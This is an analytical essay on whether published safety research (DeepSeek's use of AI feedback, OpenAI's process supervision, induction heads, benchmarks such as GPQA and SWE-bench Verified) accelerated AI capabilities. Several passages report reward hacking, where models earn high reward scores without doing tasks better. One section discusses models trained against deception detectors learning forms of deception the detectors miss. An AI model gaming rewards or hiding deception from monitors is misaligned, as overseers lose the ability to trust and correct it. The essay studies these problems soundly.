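A month later, DeepSeek used V3's preference judgements to train its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that V3 compared each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled because model judges tend to favour responses in a particular position. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a clear difference, which left 66,000. The last stage of training combined the resulting reward with further training on reasoning problems. This stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended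 requests, from 75.6 to 92.3, but its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent.

Those figures suggest that AI feedback made R1 more pleasing but hardly better at mathematics. Even the gain in pleasing people is uncertain, because ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge and DeepSeek had collected V3's preferences with the ArenaHard prompt format. R1 may partly have learned to give answers that model judges score highly. DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task better.

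DeepSeek cited Anthropic when it used the idea, but it may not have needed the paper. By 2024, widely used tests such as ArenaHard and AlpacaEval already relied on language models as judges. A developer who trusts a model to grade a test can easily think of using the grades as a reward. DeepSeek did much the same with R1, taking its judging prompt from a benchmark instead of a constitution.

The two years between the papers do not measure the counterfactual lag either. DeepSeek had adopted the method by the end of that period, possibly earlier, and slow adoption can mean that publication mattered little. If DeepSeek was waiting for a model good enough to judge, it would have waited just as long without Anthropic's paper. The counterfactual lag seems more likely to be a few months than years, although nobody has measured it.

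### From constitutions to rubrics

DeepSeek later built dedicated judge models. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 69.9 across four tests of judging when it made one judgement per question, and 71.0 when it took 32 votes. A gain of 1.1 points is small for 32 times as many judgements, so voting alone will not make a mediocre judge reliable.

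Much of the later research uses rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge checks one at a time. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a model writes the rubric as well. It receives reports of an AI agent's failed and successful runs and proposes criteria that should distinguish them. A judge then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. Such judges respond to the position and presentation of an answer as well as its content. To address this, *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward on counterexamples before training starts and keeps it fixed while it is in use.

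These systems resemble Constitutional AI because a model applies written criteria to another model's work. But their purpose is to make agents succeed at tasks, and a person no longer has to write the criteria. If they were derived from Anthropic's paper, its long-term effect on capabilities is larger than its effect on how chatbots treat users. The resemblance is weak evidence of this, because any researcher could have borrowed the idea from teachers, who have long marked essays with rubrics.

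Developers can also publish a method in outline without releasing everything a competitor needs. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports on several leading models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, show that machine-generated data forms the core of their reinforcement learning for agents. Even developers that give away their trained models withheld this data, which would take others longest to rebuild, and none described in detail how they made it. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* names this as an obstacle to improving its own method.

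### Process supervision at OpenAI

When developers reward a model only for correct final answers, they can reward bad reasoning, such as two mistakes in a mathematics problem that cancel out. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), which OpenAI first released in May 2023, compared two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model learns from a label on each step. The second approach, process supervision, appeals to safety researchers because people can follow the steps and because the reward favours reasoning that people have approved.

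A version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the solutions, one step per line, and paid labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Obvious mistakes would have taught the reward model little, so the researchers picked solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. OpenAI released the labels as a data set called PRM800K, which covers 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The researchers used 4,500 of MATH's test problems for training, which left 500 for testing.

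The process reward model estimates the probability p that each step is correct, and multiplies these estimates to score a solution with n steps:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying ten step scores of 0.95 gives a solution a score of about 0.60. If one step's score drops to 0.1, the solution's score falls to about 0.06, so one probable mistake is enough to give a solution a low score.

For each of the 500 problems, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions and had each reward model choose one. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4 per cent. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and uses no reward model, was correct on 69.6 per cent. The order was the same on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, where the three methods scored 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3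 per cent.

The two reward models had been trained on different data, so this was not a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with much smaller models, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. This let them train every small model on the same solutions and vary only the kind of label. Process supervision performed better at every data set size.

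### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up when they choose a safer method. For example, RLHF lowered some of InstructGPT's test scores. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because the safer method also performed better. Companies readily adopt such a method, since they gain from it whether or not they care about safety. But process supervision's gain of 5.8 percentage points over outcome supervision measures both the negative alignment tax and a capabilities externality.

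The claim is about performance and doesn't account for cost. A program can check the final answers in MATH for almost nothing, while step labels require people who can follow the mathematics. Lightman and colleagues also deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so the gain appears only when someone generates many solutions and picks among them. The externality is therefore smaller than the scores suggest, unless process rewards also work in training.

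Uesato and co-workers at DeepMind had already compared process and outcome supervision in 2022, on easier, grade-school mathematics. They found similar final performance, although process supervision reduced the faulty reasoning behind correct answers. OpenAI added the PRM800K labels and a stronger result on harder problems. If a label took a minute on average, PRM800K represents about 13,000 hours of work. A large company could easily pay for that, but most university groups could not.

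### Why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards

DeepSeek needed rewards for training a model, which is a harder test than choosing among finished answers. R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, learned from final answers alone. For each question it wrote 16 solutions, a program gave each solution i a reward rᵢ, and the training algorithm calculated how far that reward was above or below the average:

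Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a correct solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct, leaving aside a separate reward for using the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes every step in a correct solution more likely, including any mistakes, and every step in a wrong solution less likely, including the good ones. Process rewards should avoid this problem by crediting each step separately.

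DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models early in R1's development and abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also thought that using a model to judge the steps inevitably leads to reward hacking and requires developers to keep retraining the judge.

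The objection about reward hacking applies to reward models that judge only the outcome as well as to process supervision. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using fixed rules instead of neural reward models of either kind for reasoning tasks. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. A gain of that size therefore did not require step labels, although the result does not show how much they would have added.

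Other researchers have measured the problem that DeepSeek described. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's process reward kept rising during training while its success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers trained several reward models on different parts of the data to make cheating harder, but every model's scores kept rising. They attributed the failure to training the reward model on only 10,000 attempts, so more data might have delayed it.

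*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) agrees that process reward models are easier to exploit than outcome reward models, partly because they can favour long answers, but it ranks badly written rules as the easiest to exploit. DeepSeek's rules worked because a model can hardly fake a correct answer to a competition problem or a program that passes its tests. DeepSeek's researchers say that a dependable reward is still difficult to build for writing, where no such rule exists.

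The labels in PRM800K became less useful for another reason. According to *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025), R1 and QwQ-32B, another model trained by reinforcement learning, judged the steps of mathematical solutions better than models trained specifically as process reward models. They had learned this skill, which OpenAI paid people to teach, as a by-product of reinforcement learning on problem solving.

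### The return of step-level rewards

The method spread beyond the large developers within months. In *AutoPRM* (2024), published nine months after OpenAI's paper, researchers trained process reward models as a baseline for their own method. They took the procedure from published work, citing both OpenAI and DeepMind, but paid their own annotators to find the first serious error in each solution.

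Later researchers removed most of the need for human labellers. *PRO-Step* (2026) traces this change to projects such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. To estimate the value of a step, a model completes the solution from that step many times, and a program counts how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step might score 0.75. Anyone with a model and a set of answers can do this without PRM800K. Peiyi Wang, the first author of Math-Shepherd, later became a core contributor to R1, so the DeepSeek team that rejected process rewards knew them well.

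Work on step-level rewards continued in 2026, often with safeguards against the weakness DeepSeek had identified. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using a process reward model as the main reward and uses a verifier to control when step-level feedback applies. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step. It also reports that others have begun to train step-level judges with formal verification tools, which check reasoning mechanically. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step-by-step checking to biological laboratory protocols and cites similar work in science and medicine. These are research projects, many on specialised tasks, so they are weak evidence about how frontier developers train their main models.

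DeepMind had already published the idea of rewarding steps, which is the part of OpenAI's work that lasted. Without OpenAI's paper, researchers could have combined that idea with automatic checking of final answers, but they had little reason to try because DeepMind had found that rewarding steps performed about as well as rewarding final answers. OpenAI's better scores probably persuaded people that the later work was worth doing, which brought it forward by perhaps some months to a year.

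The same encouragement may have slowed DeepSeek, which spent time on a method it then dropped. Its account of that failure in the R1 report could keep other developers from repeating it. The report also showed them that hard problems with checkable answers were enough to train strong reasoning. It was capabilities research from the start, and it probably did more to speed up other developers than PRM800K did.

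## Interpretability findings that were reused in model design

DeepSeek adopted a training method from Anthropic and tried another from OpenAI. Interpretability research, which studies how a neural network computes its outputs internally, rarely gives other developers a method they can copy so directly, but it can show engineers what a better network would need. The best-documented case began in March 2022, when Anthropic argued that a small mechanism for repeating patterns might explain much of what language models learn from their prompts. Nine months later, a Stanford-led group was using that mechanism to test new kinds of network.

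### Induction heads

Most large language models are Transformers, networks that rely on an operation called attention to carry information from one part of a text to another. A Transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each attention layer contains several heads. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and averages those tokens' values, giving the closest matches the most weight.

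An induction head uses attention to continue a pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" comes up again a page later. A head in an early layer has already marked each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked with "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, attends to "Okafor" because its mark matches the current token, and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. This works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

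*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. The researchers measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They studied 34 Transformers during training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the abrupt improvement happened at that time instead.

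Olsson and colleagues found that switching off the induction heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, they had mainly correlational evidence, and they called their overall case preliminary. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported a similar test on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its advantage over chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

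### Why attention is expensive

Attention is good at recalling details because it keeps the whole text available, but this takes a lot of computation and memory. A head compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of N tokens takes about N²/2 comparisons, or roughly 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. The model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text.

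A state-space model instead summarises the text in a state, a list of numbers whose length stays the same. At each token i, it calculates a new state xᵢ from the previous state and the input uᵢ, and then an output yᵢ:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

The model learns the matrices A, B, C and D in training. Generating each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text is. During training, engineers can calculate all the outputs together using a fast Fourier transform, which takes work proportional to N log N for a text of N tokens, so a text of 10,000 tokens takes about 13 times as much work as one of 1,000. The drawback is that the state must contain everything the model will use later, and in 2022 state-space models still predicted text considerably worse than Transformers.

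### The H3 layer

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested state-space models on two small tasks to find out what the models lacked. Both tasks are related to the mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had described. In the induction task, a special marker appears in a sequence of 30 random tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads letter-number pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by one of the letters, and must give that letter's number.

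The table shows the percentage accuracy of two-layer models on these tasks and the perplexity of 12-layer models trained on web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. At a perplexity of 20, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
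|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state-space models could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to do both. It contains one state that holds the last few tokens and another that can hold information for the whole text, and it multiplies their contents by signals from the current token.

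To recall the pair "a 3", the layer stores the 3 in long-term memory only if the token before it was "a". It then outputs the 3 only when "a" appears again. This resembles the two steps of an induction head, although Fu and colleagues say the design was loosely inspired by linear attention, a 2020 approximation of ordinary attention that needs less compute.

H3 came within 0.4 points of the Transformer's perplexity, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0 points. The researchers then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text dataset, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable Transformer.

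The induction task seems less important in light of the table's last column. Gated State Spaces barely beat guessing on that task, yet with two attention layers its perplexity was only 0.2 points worse than the H3 hybrid's. Without attention layers, the gap between the two designs was 3 points. The large advantage H3 got from recalling tokens therefore mostly disappeared once attention layers could do the recalling.

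### Hyena and Mamba

Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), three of whom had also worked on H3, extended its design in *Hyena Hierarchy*. Hyena alternates between long-range filters and multiplication by signals from the input, and H3 is the special case with two such steps. To compare designs, the team used recall and induction tasks from interpretability research, and harder versions with more possible tokens. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less computation and no attention layers. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the Hyena operation ran about 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

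*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) used an induction task to explain a different weakness. Earlier state-space models applied the same matrices to every token, so they could not select which information to keep based on its content. Gu and Dao made several of the model's parameters depend on the current token, which lets it keep a name and ignore filler. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched Transformers twice its size, and a small version solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens.

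Mamba's basic block combines the H3 design with a standard part of the Transformer. But researchers tried special cases of input-dependent memory in 2020, before anyone had published on induction heads. *Mamba* also connects input-dependent memory to the gates that older recurrent networks use to control what they remember.

### Models that use these layers

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, reported that the H3 and Hyena papers both cited the induction-head work as a core motivation, and that the researchers behind both papers had confirmed this. The same year, Chan argued that, as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to a leading model. H3 and Hyena were small research models, and few new architectures keep their advantage as models grow, so he had good reason to discount them.

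Large models have since adopted related layers. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* describes a 397-billion-parameter model that uses Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Linear attention uses fewer computing resources than full attention, replacing the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size. According to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5*, the model repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full attention layer, so 45 of its 60 layers use linear attention. Qwen uses the same pattern in a 9-billion-parameter model.

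Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and can process a million tokens at once. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (another kind of linear attention) and 24 layers of full attention. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter Korean model whose context window grew from 128,000 tokens to a million after its developers added linear attention.

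Not all developers have made this change. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters that keeps the standard Transformer architecture. The leading American companies do not publish the architectures of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use linear attention.

Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention both store links between keys and values, which is what the associative recall task requires. For each token, the layer lets the old memory fade, looks up what it holds under the token's key k, and corrects it towards the new value v:

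W′ = WD + β (v − WDk) kᵀ

Here W is the old memory, W′ is the new one, D sets how much of the old memory survives, and β sets how much of the error to correct. Suppose the memory holds 3 under a key of length one, fading reduces this to 2.7, and the new value is 5. The error is then 2.3. With β at 0.5, the layer adds half of that error, so the memory now holds 3.85.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Gated DeltaNet fades the whole memory at one rate, while Kimi Delta Attention can keep some parts longer than others. Other developers have already used this refinement. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

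### Through the induction-head work or around it

The induction-head paper influenced these models indirectly. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) presents Gated DeltaNet as an improvement on Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, which took part of its design from H3. So Chan's claim is out of date if indirect influence counts. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) counts better state-space models among the successes of interpretability and names H3 as an example.

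But most of the components came from elsewhere. Linear attention dates from 2020, and Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall task to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and co-workers. Other researchers had combined state-space layers with attention before H3, for example in Gated State Spaces. Albert Gu, Tri Dao and Christopher Ré had worked on state-space models for years, so they had strong reason to look for those models' weaknesses even without Anthropic's help.

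Current hybrids also rely mainly on keeping some full attention for exact recall. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, explain that a fixed-size memory can hold only a limited number of exact details, so a model that has to find any detail in a very long text needs a store that grows with the text. In a small experiment, a model with a fixed-size memory failed at exact retrieval 99.4 per cent of the time, and adding one attention layer reduced its errors to zero. The added layer also gave the model more memory, so the comparison did not hold memory constant. The finding is consistent with the H3 results, in which two attention layers nearly closed the gap between a design that could do the induction task and one that could not.

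Anthropic's induction-head paper mostly gave researchers a reason to care about recall. It connected a toy task to an ability that makes large language models useful, so they could judge a new layer with little compute before training a large model. They could have arrived at this test from associative recall alone. Without the paper, H3 might have come some months later. Mamba might have been delayed less, because its designers had other reasons to make memory depend on the input.

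According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot said that its changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model. Those changes included Kimi Delta Attention, new connections between layers, a sparser network and better data, and Moonshot did not say how much of the gain came from the attention layer. Only a fraction of that layer's share can be credited to interpretability research, which may have led to some of the earlier designs it builds on a few months sooner.

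### Attention sinks

Another finding about attention has reached released models more directly. Many attention heads place much of their attention on the first token of a text, even if that token is unimportant. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Researchers call the token that receives it an attention sink.

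Gated attention adds a small gate that can reduce an attention head's output when the head has nothing to contribute. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the gate cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the largest value inside the network from about 1,053 to about 94.

Developers now use such gates in several released models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that had a gate throughout pretraining, and reports that the gate weakens attention sinks and helps the loss converge. The full attention layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 also have gates. But the measurements of attention sinks under gated attention go up to only 128,000 tokens, and Moonshot reported only benchmark scores for Kimi K3 at a million tokens. Kimi K3's performance on long texts is therefore weak evidence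 that removing sinks helped.

Potts cites the study of attention sinks as proof that interpretability improves models, but concedes that such studies are often informal and rely on intuition and trial and error. Nearly any careful attempt to find out why a network misbehaves counts as interpretability under so broad a definition. Engineers who want better models would do that work even without a safety field. The case supports the idea that understanding a network helps people improve it, but it provides little evidence about the effect of safety publications.

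### Using interpretability during training

Developers can also use measurements of a model's internal activity in training to improve the model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave the example of interpretability-assisted RLHF in an opinion he contributed to Hobbhahn and Chan's post. He expected it to help both capabilities and alignment, and wanted researchers to practise it and find out whether it works. He also said it might break the interpretability techniques and make a model's failures harder to notice.

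If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception in its internal activity, the model may become honest, or it may learn a form of deception that the detector misses. Hobbhahn and Chan compared this problem to leaking a test set. Once a detector is public, companies may train against it and end up with models that avoid only the kinds of deception researchers thought of. They recommended keeping some safety tests in reserve.

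In 2025, Anthropic researchers identified persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. By pushing a model along such a direction during fine-tuning, they could reduce how much of the trait it picked up from the training data. The method is not meant to make models more capable, but a chatbot that flatters less is a better product, so the method's externality would be mostly commercial, like that of RLHF.

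Potts wants the field to do more to improve models. In his essay, written for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, he urged researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. He also advised them to diversify away from safety, where he could not yet point to a success. For example, people noticed from the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it had become extremely flattering, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without interpretability. Nanda, by contrast, had hoped in 2023 that the field would value understanding and not give researchers status for making models better. If researchers follow Potts's advice, more interpretability papers will contain methods that developers can use immediately, and the effect of early papers will be a poor guide to the effect of later ones.

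### The 2023 debate about publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed deciding case by case how widely to share a result, by comparing how much it would help alignment with how much it would help capabilities. They thought basic insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because these can lead to new architectures or training methods. They saw less risk in techniques for detecting what a network represents, and the least in papers that find one more circuit of a known kind. Researchers would share risky results with a few trusted people at first and publish the others widely. Publication brings in newcomers and criticism, and gives the field standing in universities.

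They also warned against judging the risk by past experience, since five harmless publications do not show that a sixth, more important one will be harmless. And nobody can take a result back after other people have read it.

The induction-head paper shows how hard their test is to apply. Olsson and colleagues claimed to explain a general ability of Transformers, so the test would probably have marked their paper as risky. But Fu and colleagues mainly needed the idea that recall matters and a task that fits on one line. Anthropic's researchers could hardly have foreseen that this would help people working on a rival to the Transformer. Sharing the paper only within a small circle would have kept a central result from other safety researchers, just to hide a task much like one that had been public since 2016.

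Nate Soares, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, encouraged interpretability researchers in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) to keep their work closed once it could significantly advance the most capable systems. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that closing it early would hinder its growth. But he expected that if the field succeeded, it would find serious capabilities improvements before it had made AI safe. He wanted a network of people from different organisations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He considered secrecy about direct capabilities research much more important.

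Lucius Bushnaq, another contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, gave a reason to expect what Soares feared. He thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Developers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork, so anyone with that much understanding could probably build far better ones. On this view, the same discoveries lead to both alignment and capabilities. The lack of capabilities gains from interpretability by 2023 was therefore not reassuring, because it only reflected how little the field understood.

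A complete understanding of neural networks would plausibly benefit both safety and capabilities, but partial understanding may benefit one sooner or more than the other. A method that detects deception in one model may not show anyone how to build a smarter one. H3 is an example of the opposite. A vague idea about recall was enough to suggest a new layer, while the safety benefits of understanding induction heads are hard to identify.

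A reply to Soares's post argued that people underestimate the drawbacks of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight. If it consists largely of tools, it improves through use, as thousands of people report faults and make small changes. The commenter preferred a world in which capabilities arrive six months earlier but everyone can easily look inside their models. That preference depends on the tools working well enough to reveal dangerous behaviour, and on developers acting on what they see.

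Nanda opposed secrecy for a similar reason. He believed that getting good at interpretability was crucial and would take a large field, including academics who are excited about capabilities. He thought barriers to sharing would do that field more harm than good, and that never doing any harm was an unrealistic standard. He did worry about direct effects, and gave induction heads as an example. But he thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing whether to publish, because a project whose results would do harm if published is usually not worth doing. Stephen Casper, a researcher who also contributed to the post, agreed that it is often best to avoid such work altogether. Other participants applied the headcount argument to interpretability.

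Another commenter on Soares's post passed on a suggestion, from a conversation with Habryka and others, that developers may turn to interpretability for ideas as more expensive models make trial and error more expensive. It isn't clear that this has happened. AliceAI-Foundation's developers chose their attention layer by comparing alternatives in smaller models, which suggests that trial and error still works at a smaller scale.

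Soares and Nanda both wanted interpretability to grow, and neither thought in 2023 that it was close to producing a major capabilities advance. They disagreed more about what to prepare for. Soares's plan requires researchers to recognise a dangerous insight before they publish it, and to have a trusted network ready by then. The induction-head case casts doubt on whether they can recognise one in time, because people working on a different kind of neural network reused the finding. Nanda's approach avoids that problem but offers little protection if a single paper matters as much as Soares and Bushnaq feared.

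## Benchmarks and evaluations built for safety

People who publish a benchmark usually want AI developers to use it, whereas the researchers who studied induction heads could hardly have known who would reuse their finding. Safety researchers build tests of general ability because companies and governments can't take precautions against a dangerous capability until they notice it. But developers can use the same scores to check whether their last change made the model better.

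### Four ways a benchmark can speed up capabilities

Developers can treat a benchmark as a target and adjust their training until the score rises. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), the evaluation researcher David Rein said that models usually do badly on a new benchmark, then people iterate until it reaches saturation, when scores have almost no room left to rise. A new benchmark speeds up this work only if developers didn't already have an equally good target. One participant in the online debate *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* argued that developers already know where their models are weak, so another benchmark is extremely unlikely to change the pace.

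The tasks can also become training environments. If a program can check the answer to a coding problem, developers can use the problem to test a model or to reward it during reinforcement learning. They can copy the format and produce thousands of similar problems, so they don't need the published ones.

Evaluators also try to get better performance from a model, because a weak test setup would underestimate its abilities. They build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers the scaffold as important as the model for scores on one coding benchmark. When the foundation Open Philanthropy offered grants for benchmarks in 2023, its representative Max Nadeau said that grantees would often put some effort into building a capable agent, though he expected most of the work to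 go into measurement. The grants also supported the builders of OpenDevin, an open-source software development agent, according to a forum post republished as audio by the Nonlinear Library. The gain from such work may be short-lived. METR, the non-profit where Rein works, put a lot of effort into improving agents on its own tasks and beat several commercial scaffolds, but one observer judged that waiting six months for a better model would have achieved more.

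Finally, a striking result can attract money and attention, even if nobody who reads about it ever sees the test.

### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein and his colleagues built it for research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), they hoped that such hard questions would allow realistic experiments. For example, a researcher could give a non-expert an AI adviser and see whether together they reach the answer experts agreed on.

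The experiment works only if the non-expert can't look up the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts scored 34 per cent on GPQA after more than half an hour each with the web, and that experts in the relevant field scored 65 per cent. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on this subset at release, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

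Those properties made GPQA just as useful for comparing frontier models, and Diamond became a standard part of launch announcements. Google reported 91.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, leaving later models little room to improve. GPQA's creators had released all the questions and answers, but in a password-protected file, and they asked users not to post examples online.

Developers featured GPQA prominently in launch announcements, which shows that they wanted a good score but not that they changed their training to get one. A developer that cheated by training on the 198 questions would have ended up with a misleading score and hardly any new capability, because so few questions teach a model very little science. GPQA more plausibly encouraged companies to buy similar questions from people with doctorates, though they had reason to do that anyway because customers want help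 with scientific and technical work.

Humanity's Last Exam has a similar history, although its makers intended it to measure general knowledge from the start. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, released it in early 2025. Leading models were already scoring around 90 per cent on older knowledge tests, and the organisers wanted to give scientists and policymakers a test that still distinguished between models. They collected questions from specialists in about a hundred subjects, published 2,500 of them, and kept others private to detect models that had learned the public ones. The best models scored below 10 per cent at first, and Google reported 37.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro later that year.

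Part of that rise occurred because the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which made the starting scores artificially low. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the organisers may have kept the question after one wrong answer, and the same model could get it right on the next attempt. The rest of the rise does not show that anyone aimed at the exam, because a better general model will know more about ancient languages and organic chemistry even if its developers have never heard of the exam.

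### SWE-bench Verified

A coding benchmark could have had a larger effect, because AI companies have found many of their customers in software. SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so the benchmark understated models' ability.

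OpenAI's Preparedness team, which watches for dangerous capabilities, helped produce a corrected version of SWE-bench in August 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one, and kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), tracking progress in autonomous software engineering is part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for catastrophic risks. OpenAI published all 500 problems, and the fixes were already public in the projects' repositories.

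GPT-4o solved about a third of the problems when the benchmark appeared. The best score had reached 80.9 per cent by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found that 59.4 per cent of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one case, the tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned.

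OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorised. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number. This is direct evidence that the models had seen some of the material in training, but they may have seen it in the projects' public code, which many developers train on, rather than in a copy of the benchmark. This kind of contamination also makes the benchmark a worse measure of ability without increasing the ability, because a model that has memorised an old repair to a web framework is no better at other repairs.

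The method for making the 500 problems is more useful to developers than the problems themselves. Developers can take any project with a public history, undo a fix, and reward a model for restoring it. Academic groups soon did this. SWE-Gym, for example, turned about 2,400 fixes from other projects into training tasks and used them to improve open models. This is the clearest example of a benchmark's format becoming training material, but the format came from the original SWE-bench, which was not a safety project. The Preparedness team made the score more trustworthy, so any contribution safety work made to capabilities here came only from that added trust.

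SWE-bench Verified could have sped up progress in coding somewhat, because companies compared themselves on it at nearly every launch. Without it, though, customers would still have told them which coding tasks failed. Scores also rose quickly on its successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models went from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent on the public part of that test in eight months, before the company began to look for flaws in it too. That rise could reflect real progress, training on similar tasks, contamination, or a mixture of all three.

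### METR's time horizons

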